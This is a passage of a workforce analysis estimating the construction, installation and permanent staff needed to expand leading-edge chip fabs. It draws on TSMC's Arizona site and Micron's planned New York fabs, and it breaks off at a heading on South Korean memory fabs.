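# How many skilled workers an explosive expansion of chip manufacturing would need

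## The people who build and run a chip fab

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay down, pattern and etch layer after layer of material until each wafer holds hundreds of chips. The processors that train and run AI systems come from leading-edge fabs, which use the most advanced processes in mass production. Very few companies operate such fabs, and the largest is Taiwan's TSMC.

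People who study fast AI progress care about chip fabs because AI systems get their computing power from chips. Some of their scenarios assume that the world's capacity to make advanced chips grows tenfold or more within a decade. Software can take over much of the design and planning, but somebody still has to weld the pipes and repair the machines. If fabs still need people for that work, the supply of those workers may limit how fast capacity can grow.

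### Why companies build fabs in modules

Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a four-level building about 70 feet tall. About 1,200 production machines, which the industry calls tools, stand in a cleanroom. A deck of fans above them keeps particles out of the air. The level below the cleanroom holds pumps, transformers and power cabinets, and the level below that holds electrical panels and the main pipes.

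Much of the construction work is joining these levels together. According to figures from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, reported in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, a very large fab has 2,000 tools. Each needs an average of 50 connections for gases, chemicals, power and other services, or about 100,000 in total. Such a fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4 billion to $6 billion. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) put equipment at about half the cost of a new fab, a lower share than Exyte's figures imply.

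The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Chipmakers usually add large amounts of capacity by dividing a site into modules, also called phases, each with its own cleanroom and schedule. TSMC's Fab 18 in southern Taiwan is typical. According to Evertiq's *TSMC prepares advanced 5nm process production*, the company planned to start building the second module in the third quarter of 2018 and the third a year later, with the first two in production in 2020 and the third in 2021. Together, the three would process more than a million wafers a year, or roughly 28,000 a month each. Later reports in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* are consistent with that size, with two or three modules at the same site reaching about 60,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2023.

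This arrangement lets the first module earn money while crews are still building the last, and electricians who finish one module can move to the next. The company can also delay later modules. At TSMC's Arizona site, the timetable for the fifth and sixth modules depends on customer demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

Modules also make the word "fab" ambiguous. TSMC's "Fab 18" is a whole site. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls a fab large only above 100,000 wafer starts a month, which would take three or four modules of the size TSMC planned at Fab 18. An estimate that uses the staff of a three-module site as the staff of one module will be three times too high. To avoid this, each module counts as one fab in all the estimates that follow.

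### Construction trades

The first and largest workforce puts up the building and fits it out. *Closing the Loop*, by the US contractor JE Dunn, divides the job into three phases. The first, the base build, produces the shell and its supporting systems, and ends when fans hold the interior at positive air pressure. In the second, crews run smaller pipes from the mains to where each tool will connect. In the last, tool installation, they set the tools in place and hook them up.

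The skilled trades that do this work include pipefitters, welders, electricians and carpenters. A pipefitter usually learns through a four- or five-year apprenticeship with about 2,000 paid hours a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. To work on a fab, a qualified tradesperson must still learn more, including contamination control and safety rules specific to chipmaking, writes Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska for the industry association SEMI. General construction workers can move into tasks such as building cleanrooms, but McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* warns that they face a steep learning curve.

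Apprentices work while they learn, so people who start training today can help build a fab that breaks ground today, even though their five years of training will outlast most fab construction. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the lead contractor at Intel's Ohio site expected apprentices to make up 30 percent of its construction workforce. A trade can therefore add workers to a site well before it has more fully qualified members, as long as it has enough experienced people to supervise the apprentices.

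### Tool installers

The second workforce comes from the companies that make the fab's machines. The trades first connect power and some of the gases to a machine. Once that work has passed a safety check, engineers from the equipment maker and the chipmaker begin to set the machine up. The trades return later to connect the chemicals and, finally, the flammable and toxic gases. *Field Service Engineer*, a job advertisement from the equipment maker ASML, describes the role as installing, repairing and maintaining the company's machines at customers' sites.

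ASML needs three to six months to train an engineer for simple maintenance and longer for complex repairs, Cherney reported for Reuters in November 2025. ASML (2020) said a novice needs 18 months to learn to work independently on its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. That year the company opened a center in Taiwan to train 360 such engineers annually with 14 trainers, or about 26 per trainer. ASML expects its newer center in Phoenix to train more than 1,000 engineers a year, and eventually 2,000. It likes to recruit people who serviced fighter jets in the US military, so some recruits already have maintenance experience. But a new fab needs installers from many suppliers besides ASML. Companies that answered the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey named nearly 300 equipment suppliers.

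A shortage at this stage can hold up an otherwise finished building. When TSMC delayed the opening of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, it blamed a lack of workers with the expertise to install equipment. That description could cover both the pipefitters who hook up tools and the vendors' engineers. Local building unions disputed that there was a shortage.

Many installers stay on at the fab after the equipment is installed. ASML employs about 700 people in Arizona, including hundreds of engineers it stations in customers' fabs (ASML, 2025). These engineers work in the fab every day, but the chipmaker's headcount does not include them.

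### Permanent staff

The third workforce runs the fab once it is open. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) divides its technical workers into two groups. Technicians and operators, who usually have less than a four-year degree, run the production line and maintain, calibrate and repair the tools. Scientists and engineers design the production steps and correct them when chips come out faulty. A typical example is the process engineer, who works to keep output consistent and defects few. Scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the US fabrication workforce.

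Technicians take less time to train than engineers. Community colleges in Arizona offer a ten-day, forty-hour course that covers cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools. Intel's apprenticeship for technicians who look after a fab's building systems lasts a year, and an associate's degree normally takes two. An engineer needs at least a bachelor's degree, and employers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that engineers new to the chip industry typically need one to two more years of specialized training, for a total of five or six years from the start of university. A chemical engineer who moves from another industry needs only the specialized training, so the pace of hiring depends heavily on how many experienced engineers chipmakers can recruit from other industries.

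### What a "construction job" counts

A fab's permanent staff is fairly simple to count, because a fab that employs 2,000 people this year will probably employ about as many next year. The construction crew, however, grows, peaks and disperses, so a published number of "construction jobs" may refer to any of several quantities.

A hypothetical fab takes four years to build, with 2,000 workers on site throughout the first year, 6,000 throughout the second, 5,000 throughout the third and 3,000 throughout the fourth. The peak on-site workforce is 6,000. A job-year is one person working for one year, so the project takes 2,000 + 6,000 + 5,000 + 3,000 = 16,000 job-years, an average of 4,000 workers over the four years. If each worker stays for eight months on average, 24,000 different people will have worked there. The company could truthfully announce 6,000, 16,000 or 24,000 construction jobs.

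Now suppose that the company builds a second, identical fab, either after the first or alongside it.

| Measure | One fab | Two fabs, one after the other | Two fabs at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on-site workforce | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Everyone who ever worked there | 24,000 | 24,000 to 48,000 | up to 48,000 |
| Job-years | 16,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Average workers on site | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

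Of the three measures, only job-years can be added across the two fabs in both cases. Peak workforces can be added only if the peaks coincide, and the total number of individuals depends on how many people from the first fab also work on the second.

Official figures use all of these measures. CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024) forecast more than 20,000 "unique accumulated construction jobs", which is a count of individuals. In 2021 the White House said an infrastructure law would create jobs for millions. *White House Uses ‘Job-Years,’ Not Jobs, to Tout Infrastructure Law*, a fact-check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, explained that this meant job-years. The underlying forecast was for 4.15 million job-years in total, with a peak of about 872,000 additional jobs.

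Figures often come with no definition. The US Department of Commerce expects a further $100 billion of investment by TSMC to create 40,000 construction jobs over four years. This could mean 40,000 job-years, with about 10,000 people at work at any one time, or 40,000 people at work throughout, which would be 160,000 job-years. Intel's guide gives 6,000 construction workers for a typical fab, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte of 6,000 to 8,000. More than 4,000 built Intel's Fab 42, according to ENR's *Intel's $20B Arizona Chip Plant Project Poised to Make National Impact*. Averaging these numbers could be misleading, because nothing shows that they measure the same thing.

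Work-hours are much safer to use. Exyte's very large fab takes 30 to 40 million work-hours, or 15,000 to 20,000 job-years at 2,000 hours a year. Blaschitz put the time to build a fab in the United States at 38 months, which gives an average of about 4,700 to 6,300 workers. The true average on site must be higher, since his 38 months include permits and design. A very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. Working the same number of hours in that time would require 9,000 to 12,000 people at once, though Taiwanese crews probably need fewer hours because they have so much practice.

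### Two formulas and a test

Two simple products turn figures like these into totals for many fabs:

*Operating staff = number of fabs × staff per fab*

*Construction workforce = fabs under construction × average workers on site per fab*

The number of fabs under construction is the number started each year multiplied by the years each one takes. A company that starts eight of the hypothetical fabs a year, with four years for each, has 32 under way and needs 32 × 4,000 = 128,000 construction workers. If it learns to build each fab in two years with the same total labor, it has 16 under way with 8,000 workers on each, and still needs 128,000. Building faster produces chips sooner, but it reduces the workforce only if each fab also takes fewer total hours of labor. Eight a year is a realistic pace for the largest chipmaker. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025* quotes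 TSMC executive Cliff Hou as saying that the company built about three fabs a year from 2017 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, and planned eight wafer fabs and a packaging plant for 2025.

The number of operating staff depends on how many fabs exist, while the number of construction workers depends on how many a company or country is adding. If an industry with 100 fabs goes from adding 10 a year to adding 25, it soon needs two and a half times as many builders, but its operating staff grows by only a quarter in the first year that 25 new fabs open. If it stops expanding, it still needs the operating staff but has no work for the builders. Neither formula includes tool installers unless someone deliberately adds them, so both totals are probably somewhat low.

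Even if a plan needs many workers, labor holds it back only if labor is the binding constraint, the input whose scarcity sets the pace. One can find the binding constraint by comparing how fast each input can grow with how fast the plan requires it to grow. A plan to double capacity every three years requires growth of 26 percent a year and, if each fab takes the same inputs as before, 26 percent more of every input each year. Suppose that the skilled trades could grow by 15 percent a year, engineers by 20 percent and the output of tools by 10 percent. Tools would then be the binding constraint, capacity would double in about seven years, and training more pipefitters would not shorten that time. If toolmakers could increase output by 30 percent a year, the trades would become the binding constraint, and capacity would double in about five years.

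Yue writes that skilled labor, not capital or technology, is the biggest constraint on the current boom. This is a contractor's view of a market in which fabs and data centers compete for the same electricians, and it may well be true of Arizona but not of the world as a whole. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, lithography machines for the largest wafers had an average lead time of 95 weeks, which shows a long wait but not how fast the makers could expand.

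The labor needed per fab can also fall. Contractors already assemble racks of piping off-site. If such methods cut the labor in each fab by 5 percent a year, the workforce in the plan above would need to grow by about 20 percent a year instead of 26. How fast a workforce can grow is harder to establish. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US plumbers and pipefitters will rise by only a few percent in a decade, but that forecast is for an ordinary economy, and the trade could surely grow faster if fab builders doubled the wage.

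## TSMC in Arizona: headcounts at a new leading-edge site

TSMC's site in north Phoenix offers the fullest public record of how many people a company needs to start leading-edge production in a place where it has never made chips. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. It broke ground on the first fab in April 2021 and began large-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study of the local labor market. The second fab's building is complete and production there should begin in 2027, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

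Until July 2026, TSMC planned to have six wafer fabs, two plants for advanced packaging (joining finished chips together) and a research center at the site. That month it added four more facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the new total as 12 fabs and packaging plants, so at most ten would be wafer fabs. Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive announced another $100 billion on December 4, the day the company broke ground on the fifth fab, bringing the potential total to $365 billion.

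### The construction crew

The project employed 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers in late November 2026, according to *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026). Cirrone places these workers at a new south campus, but the figure more likely covers the whole site, because TSMC did not dedicate the south campus until the following week. TSMC's own figure is more than 12,000 construction jobs across its expansion projects (EconoTimes, *TSMC Arizona Buildout Projected to Support More Than 21,000 Jobs*, 2026). The eventual peak could be higher, since work on the fifth fab has barely begun.

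If that crew was working on three or four fabs at various stages, each had 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Exyte's work-hours for a very large fab implied an average of 4,700 to 6,300 workers, so the Arizona numbers look reasonable for more ordinary-sized modules.

Other figures for the site are running totals of everyone who has worked there. TSMC (2022) announced that more than 10,000 construction workers had helped build it by December 2022. Four years later Phoenix's mayor put the total at roughly 30,000, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026). She also said that 4,000 union tradespeople were working there that month, which would be between a quarter and a third of the crew on site at the time.

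The 30,000 already exceeds the 2024 forecast of just over 20,000 people for the first three fabs, although the third is unfinished. Some of the 30,000 must have worked on later phases. The forecast came from the Greater Phoenix Economic Council, a local development agency, according to *TSMC Arizona*, NIST's page on the project.

The best-known figure, 40,000 construction jobs over four years, is the least useful. *TSMC Arizona Celebrates the Groundbreaking for Third Fab Facility*, an article in a Phoenix business magazine, ties it to the $100 billion that TSMC added in March 2025. In December 2026 TSMC again projected more than 40,000, this time for the whole buildout, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). By then the planned investment had grown by more than half, so at least one of the two projections cannot be based on a careful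 estimate of the labor required. If 40,000 is a count of individual workers, three-quarters of them had already worked on the site before the fifth fab rose above ground level.

The White House projected more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Breaks Ground on TSMC Arizona Expansion Tied to $365 Billion Plan* (2026). That total includes 43,000 construction jobs and 18,000 technicians and engineers, but leaves more than 39,000 jobs undescribed. The 12,000 to 15,000 people on site at one time are a much better starting point for estimating how many workers many fabs would need.

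As a condition of its federal grant, TSMC committed to a registered apprenticeship rate of at least 15 percent on the construction site, according to CHIPS for America. That would mean roughly 1,800 to 2,250 apprentices on the present crew. Intel's contractor in Ohio expected twice that share, so a builder short of qualified people could probably use a higher proportion of apprentices than TSMC promised.

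### Workers from Taiwan and the late opening

By March 2025 an estimated 1,000 Taiwanese workers had also moved to Arizona to work for TSMC, according to a news story reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. TSMC employed a little over 3,000 people at the fab around then, so the newcomers may have made up as much as a third of the staff. The share would be lower if some of them worked on construction or tool installation. The estimate probably leaves out technicians who came for a few weeks or months.

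Even a small number of experienced workers can matter a lot to a new fab, because they train everyone else. TSMC could temporarily transfer them from its fabs in Taiwan to a single American site. If it opened dozens of fabs at once, it would have far fewer to send to each, and losing them would hurt the fabs in Taiwan.

The first fab was delayed by a matter of months, less than the announcements suggested. In December 2022 TSMC expected it to start production in 2024 and the second fab to follow in 2026. TSMC later moved the first fab's date to 2025, blaming a shortage of equipment installers that local unions disputed. The fab began volume production in late 2024, within the year TSMC had originally named.

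TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months from groundbreaking to production. Blaschitz's figures were 38 months for an American fab and about 20 for a Taiwanese one, so TSMC would probably have needed about three years in Arizona even with enough installers. That leaves roughly half a year to attribute to the labor shortage, the pandemic and the company's inexperience with American contractors and permits. The true excess is somewhat larger, because Blaschitz's 38 months include permits and design, while TSMC's 42 to 44 months start at groundbreaking. Labor may also partly explain why American fabs normally take longer to build, since crews that rarely build fabs will be slower on each one.

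The second fab slipped further, with its production date moving from 2026 to 2028 by November 2024, though TSMC has since brought it forward to 2027. If TSMC had run out of electricians and pipefitters, it could hardly have sped up one fab while starting others. The unions disputed that there was a shortage in 2023. If there was one, it was probably a shortage of one kind of experience at one stage of the work, and it seems to have eased within two years.

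### Permanent staff

TSMC reported more than 3,000 employees at its Arizona fab in early 2025 and more than 3,500 in the state by July 2026, including anyone already hired for the second fab. Between the groundbreaking and early 2025, the company added an average of about 800 people a year. Its technician jobs don't require a college degree, and it offers free training for them. It also set up an apprenticeship for technicians who maintain the building's systems, with $5 million for paid training hours and college tuition.

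TSMC's plans for permanent staff have grown with its investment, but the published totals do not all cover the same employers. In 2022 the company promised 10,000 "high-tech jobs" from two fabs, 4,500 of them at TSMC itself. The latest projection, 18,000 "on-site employees", could include equipment makers' engineers stationed at the site.

| Date | Plan | Permanent staff | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|---|
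| December 2022 | Two fabs, $40 billion | 4,500 at TSMC | More than 10,000 individuals to date |
| November 2024 | Three fabs, $65 billion | 6,000 direct jobs | More than 20,000 individuals in total |
| March 2025 | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, $165 billion | "Tens of thousands" of high-tech jobs | 40,000 jobs over four years |
| July 2026 | 12 fabs and packaging plants, $265 billion | No specific figure | No specific figure |
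| December 2026 | Potentially $365 billion | More than 18,000 on-site employees | More than 40,000 jobs |

Some of these numbers fit a simple pattern. The first fab employed about 3,000 people, and TSMC planned for 4,500 at two fabs and 6,000 at three. Each fab after the first therefore adds about 1,500:

*Permanent staff at a site = 1,500 + 1,500 × number of fabs*

For ten wafer fabs the formula gives 16,500, which would leave about 1,500 of the 18,000 for packaging and research. The match is encouraging but weak evidence. The 18,000 may include workers for buildings TSMC added in December, or other companies' employees. TSMC's planners may also have assumed a fixed number of people per fab, in which case the formula only recovers their assumption. The site has not yet run two fabs at once, so nobody has seen whether the second needs half as many people as the first.

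A second fab at the same site will probably need fewer workers than the first. A site needs one purchasing department, one human resources office and one finance team whether it has one fab or six. TSMC also expects to finish a single water reclamation plant in 2028, whose operators will serve several fabs. Process engineers at the first fab have to get the production steps working with new staff and new local suppliers, while engineers at the second can copy the settings and ask the first fab's engineers for help when something goes wrong.

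A new site also hires ahead of its needs. The second fab's future staff can learn the work only in the first, and they count toward its headcount until they move. If many of the first 3,000 employees are in this group, the formula's fixed 1,500 partly reflects early hiring, and 2,000 per fab (6,000 divided by three) is the safer figure for a site of any size. TSMC's original plan gives this reading some support, because when the company announced the project in May 2020, it expected the first fab to employ only about 1,600 people. It may simply have underestimated, though.

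A hundred fabs would need 300,000 permanent staff if each stood alone on a new site, 200,000 at the average per fab for a three-fab site, and 165,000 if the industry built ten to a site and the formula held.

### Staff per 1,000 wafer starts

Fabs differ in size, so a fairer comparison is permanent employees per 1,000 monthly wafer starts. TSMC's 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafer starts a month. Construction Owners' *TSMC Expands Arizona Footprint With New Land Purchase* reports that the first fab now appears to run at or near full capacity, with an estimated 24,000. With 3,000 employees, that is 125 per 1,000 starts (3,000 ÷ 24), or 150 at the planned 20,000.

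| Case | Staff | Monthly wafer starts | Staff per 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab as planned in 2020 | 1,600 | 20,000 | 80 |
| First fab with its early 2025 staff | 3,000 | 20,000 to 24,000 | 125 to 150 |
| First fab with all Arizona staff in July 2026 | 3,500 | 20,000 to 24,000 | 146 to 175 |
| Three fabs as planned, if all are the same size | 6,000 | 60,000 to 72,000 | 83 to 100 |
| Each fab after the first, same size | 1,500 | 20,000 to 24,000 | 63 to 75 |
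| Intel's Fab 52 at full capacity | 3,000 | 40,000 | 75 |

Intel's Fab 52, southeast of Phoenix, began production in the last quarter of 2025. The usual figures for it are 3,000 jobs and 40,000 wafer starts a month, or 75 jobs per 1,000 monthly wafer starts. That ratio is 50–60% of the one at TSMC's first fab and about the same as at TSMC's later fabs. The later fabs are the proper comparison because Intel built Fab 52 on a campus where it already ran fabs.

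Even that agreement may be a coincidence. In 2021, Intel promised the 3,000 jobs for its new Fabs 52 and 62 combined. If Fab 52 accounts for only half of them, its ratio drops to about 38. Intel could also staff a new fab with people from its older ones, and its Arizona workforce shrank from 2024 to 2025, while it was preparing to open Fab 52. The 3,000 is a promise made before construction, and the 40,000 is what the fab could make at full capacity. TSMC's first fab is the only one in the table whose staff and output figures are both close to observed values.

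Most of these cases fall between 65 and 150 staff per 1,000 monthly wafer starts. The low end suits additions to an established site, and the high end suits a first fab in a new region. More advanced processes take more steps per wafer, so future fabs may need more people for the same number of starts unless they automate further.

### Jobs in Maricopa County

Company headcounts can include workers hired away from other local projects, such as an electrician who leaves a hospital project to work on a fab, so they don't show how many workers the local labor market gained. Wu and Liu tried to measure that net gain in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and where TSMC and Intel have together committed about $300 billion.

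They used quarterly employment counts from 2015 to 2025, which come from unemployment insurance records and cover about 95 percent of US jobs. The counts leave out the self-employed. The study looks at 11 industries: chip manufacturing, two branches of construction and eight groups of suppliers. The method, synthetic difference-in-differences, compares the county with an artificial version of itself. For each industry, Wu and Liu took the 40 counties whose employment in that industry had been closest to Maricopa's before the pandemic. They excluded its six neighbors, where some of the effects might spill over, and any county with more than $10 billion of new chip investment. They then weighted the 40 counties so that their combined employment followed Maricopa's as closely as possible up to TSMC's groundbreaking in 2021. The estimated effect is the difference in growth after that date:

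*Effect = (Maricopa after − Maricopa before) − (comparison counties after − comparison counties before)*

| Industry | Average gain, April 2021 to December 2025 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential building construction | 4,200 jobs (33%) | 6,000 jobs (47%) |
| Building equipment contractors, such as electricians and plumbers | 5,500 jobs (13%) | 8,900 jobs (21%) |
| Eight supplier industries | 7,100 jobs | 11,600 jobs |
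| Chip manufacturing | No measurable change | 1,300 jobs fewer (−7%) |

Construction and suppliers together gained 16,800 jobs on average and 26,500 in 2025. A summary of *Where the CHIPS Fall* on the bank's website gives a lower average of 11,600 to 16,400 jobs but shows the same pattern across industries.

The method would give wrong results if something else had happened in Maricopa County, but not in the comparison counties, at about the same time. Wu and Liu checked remote work and population growth and found that neither could explain the results. Data centers are a more serious concern. Phoenix is one of the largest US markets for them, and their builders employ the same electricians, so part of the construction gain may be due to data centers. The supplier estimates are also less certain than the totals suggest. There was a clear increase in four of the eight supplier industries under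 one statistical test, but in only one industry under a stricter test.

Even so, the construction result agrees fairly well with the builders' figures. An average of 9,700 extra construction jobs over four and three-quarter years comes to about 46,000 job-years. Exyte puts a very large fab at 15,000 to 20,000 job-years, so that is enough for two or three. In the same period, TSMC finished its first fab and did much of the work on its second, while Intel built Fab 52 and worked on Fab 62. The estimate leaves out some trades, such as foundation contractors, and workers who switched from other local projects.

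Construction wages in the county also grew faster than in the comparison counties, but the difference was much smaller than for employment. Employers in Phoenix evidently hired thousands of extra builders without having to raise pay dramatically. A single county can do this because workers will drive or move there from the rest of the country. If many places expanded at once, they would all be recruiting from one another, so the wage increase in Phoenix is probably a poor guide to the increase a worldwide buildout would require.

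Wu and Liu say that little of the gain was in manufacturing partly because chip production uses a lot of equipment and few people. US chipmakers invested about $100,000 per employee in 2022, against $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole. They also say that specialized suppliers kept their factories elsewhere, because a supplier will move production to Arizona only once the fabs there buy enough to justify the cost. More than 80 percent of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services. Imports from Taiwan of chemicals, metal products and machinery rose faster in Arizona than in other states, which fits this account. Making these imports takes labor, so the county's figures understate how many people its fabs depend on. In a global expansion, the factories in Taiwan and elsewhere would have to hire as well.

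The remaining reason is that TSMC was hiring while Intel was cutting jobs. Since TSMC employed 3,000 or more people and the county still had a net loss of 1,300, its other chipmakers, chiefly Intel, must have had over 4,000 fewer workers in 2025 than the comparison predicts. Chip employment in the comparison counties grew until mid-2024 and then fell, so TSMC probably did most of its hiring for the first fab, at about 800 people a year, while chipmakers elsewhere in the country were also adding staff. It has been able to recruit experienced workers who lost their jobs only since mid-2024, and companies that all tried to expand at the same time would not have such workers to recruit.

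## Memory fabs in New York and South Korea: building in sequence or all at once

In late 2026 TSMC had several Arizona fabs under construction at the same time. Micron, the only US maker of memory chips, plans to build four fabs one after another in Clay, near Syracuse, New York. Its larger South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK hynix, are building several fabs at once. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix all make DRAM, the working memory of computers, which AI processors need in large amounts.

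### Micron's plan for Clay

The four fabs would have 2.4 million square feet of cleanroom, or about 600,000 each, and cost more than $100 billion over at least 20 years, according to Nehme (2026), in *Micron NY Update*. Because the project receives a federal grant, the government had to study its effects on the surrounding area, including the labor market. NIST, the federal agency that houses the chip grant program, published the results in *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*.

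A noise study in the appendices, published by CHIPS for America (2025), divides the construction of each fab into stages.

| Stage | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation and excavation | 6 months | 4 months |
| Underground utilities | 6 months | 3 months |
| Foundations | 8 months | 8 months |
| Erecting the building | 18 months | 18 months |
| Final site work | 5 months | 5 months |
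| Start to finish, with overlaps | 35 months | 30 months |

The second fab's schedule is five months shorter than the first's, and the entire difference comes before foundation work starts. Micron's planners evidently did not assume that an experienced crew would put up the second building any faster.

Micron expects to need about 4,200 construction workers on site each day when construction of each fab peaks. In the draft, those peaks fall in 2027, 2031, 2035 and 2041, and work on each fab starts only when the one before it is complete. According to ConstructConnect, the final statement of November 2025 keeps the 4,200 figure and has each peak lasting about six months. Micron's forecast in the draft of 12,436 people on site in 2041 is consistent with that figure, since about 8,200 of them would be permanent staff, leaving about 4,200 construction workers.

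The 4,200 figure is lower than the average of 4,700 to 6,300 workers implied by Exyte's work-hours for a very large fab. One likely reason is that Micron plans to have large sections assembled elsewhere, possibly outside the region. The figure doesn't count the people who weld those sections, though any national or worldwide estimate has to include them. It also leaves out the crews who will bring power, gas and water to the site.

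NIST's community impact report on the grant forecasts 4,500 construction jobs in New York. That is far too few to include everyone who will work there over 16 years, so it is probably another estimate of the peak workforce. TSMC's 20,000 is a count of individuals, so comparing the two figures would make Micron's project look much smaller than it is.

The five counties around Clay have about 779,000 residents and had 14,318 construction jobs in 2022. Even a single fab, with 4,200 workers at its peak, would need the equivalent of 29 percent of that construction workforce. The draft cautiously assumes that 64 percent of the workers will come from within 90 miles, while Micron and its local partners think 76 percent is possible for the first fab. That would mean 2,700 to 3,200 workers from within 90 miles and 1,000 to 1,500 from farther away. The draft predicts temporary shortages and higher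 pay in some specialized trades.

Recruitment has gone well so far. According to Micron (2026), more than 80 percent of the workers on site up to July 2026 were New York residents. But New York State extends far beyond the 90-mile circle, and those workers were mostly clearing and excavating the site. Micron will find it harder to hire locally when it needs thousands of pipefitters and electricians with cleanroom experience.

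Micron expects 8,200 permanent staff when the fourth fab is operating in 2041 and 9,000 when the site reaches full capacity in 2045. At full capacity that is 2,250 per fab, close to the 2,000 per fab that TSMC planned for a site with three. Micron based its estimate on its existing fabs around the world and put only a tenth of the staff in support jobs such as purchasing, finance and IT. If that share is right, the four fabs would have only about 900 support workers between them, so a large site would save few people by sharing departments. This favors the simple estimate of about 2,000 people per fab over the formula that fitted TSMC's plans, in which each extra fab needs only 1,500.

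### The two-year delay

The final statement postponed the opening of the first fab from 2028 to 2030. Construction was originally to run from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2028, but The Central New York Business Journal gives the new dates as the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030. Micron now allows a little over four years for construction, up from about two and a half.

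In a statement published by WRVO (2025), Micron attributed the change to how long other companies had taken to build fabs on new sites in the United States. Micron did not break ground in Clay until January 2026, so the delay seems to reflect a forecast, based on projects like TSMC's, that American fabs take about four years to build.

The estimate stayed at 4,200 workers when the schedule grew from two and a half years to four. The same amount of work spread over the longer period should have needed an average crew about 40 percent smaller. Micron may expect the job to take more work-hours than it first thought, or it may not have updated its labor estimate.

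Construction might also go faster than the new schedule. Micron poured the first concrete in July 2026, more than three months ahead of plan. The number of workers on site should reach about 3,000 in 2027, according to *Micron Project Expected to Reach 3,000 Construction Workers* (2026), an article from SMACNA, a trade association of sheet metal contractors.

### One fab at a time or four together

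If Micron built all four fabs together and their peaks coincided, it would need 4 × 4,200 = 16,800 construction workers, more than the five counties had in 2022. The number from outside the area would grow faster than the total. If Micron could recruit at most 3,200 people within 90 miles, one fab would need 1,000 workers from farther away, and four fabs would need 13,600.

A crew of that size has a precedent in Phoenix, where TSMC had 12,000 to 15,000 builders in late 2026. But Phoenix is a much bigger city than Syracuse, and TSMC took more than five years to reach that number.

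Micron could also let the fabs overlap. Suppose each one takes four years to build, with an average of 1,000 workers on site in the first year, 3,000 in the second, 4,000 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. These averages are invented, but they fit a six-month peak of 4,200 and the 3,000 workers expected in 2027. Each fab would then take 10,000 job-years, and all four would take 40,000 on any schedule.

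| Time between starts | Years to finish all four | Average crew in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (no overlap) | 16 | 4,000 |
| 2 years | 10 | 5,000 |
| 1 year | 7 | 10,000 |
| None (all at once) | 4 | 16,000 |

Starting a fab every two years requires a crew only a quarter larger than building them strictly in sequence, and finishes the site six years sooner. It also provides steadier work, because the crew stays at 5,000 from the third year to the eighth as each fab winds down and the next one gets busy. With no overlap, the crew falls from 4,000 in the third year to 1,000 in the fifth, when the second fab starts. Three-quarters of the workers would have to find other jobs, and Micron would have to rehire them or hire replacements two years later.

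One crew can therefore build all four fabs in sequence only if its members are willing to leave between peaks and return. In Micron's draft schedule, the peaks are four to six years apart. An apprentice pipefitter who started at the first peak would be nearly or fully qualified by the second, and would be very useful to Micron if still in the area. But many will probably have moved away by then to build a fab or data center for another company.

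Micron is using a shorter interval at its headquarters in Boise, Idaho, where it expects the first wafers from one new fab in mid-2027 and from a second in late 2028. *Idaho Laborers boom as Micron buildout takes off* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that the local branch of the laborers' union has nearly doubled its membership in three years, mainly because of the chip plants. That is growth of almost 26 percent a year, about what every trade would need if chip capacity doubled every three years. But laborers need much less training than pipefitters, and one branch can grow by recruiting nearby construction workers or attracting members from other states.

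Micron's slow schedule in Clay may reflect uncertain demand rather than a shortage of workers. Memory prices rise and fall sharply, and a company that opened four huge fabs at once might not be able to sell all the chips. Micron says it will adjust its plans to the market. In July 2026, with AI driving up demand, it raised its planned US spending from $200 billion to more than $250 billion through 2035.

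The order of construction also determines how quickly Micron must hire permanent staff. If the first fab opens in 2030 and the site reaches 9,000 employees in 2045, Micron has to add about 600 a year, compared with the 800 a year TSMC added in Arizona. If all four fabs were built together in four years, Micron would have to hire and train more than 2,000 a year, with no working fab on the site to train them in.

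### Crews at Pyeongtaek and Yongin

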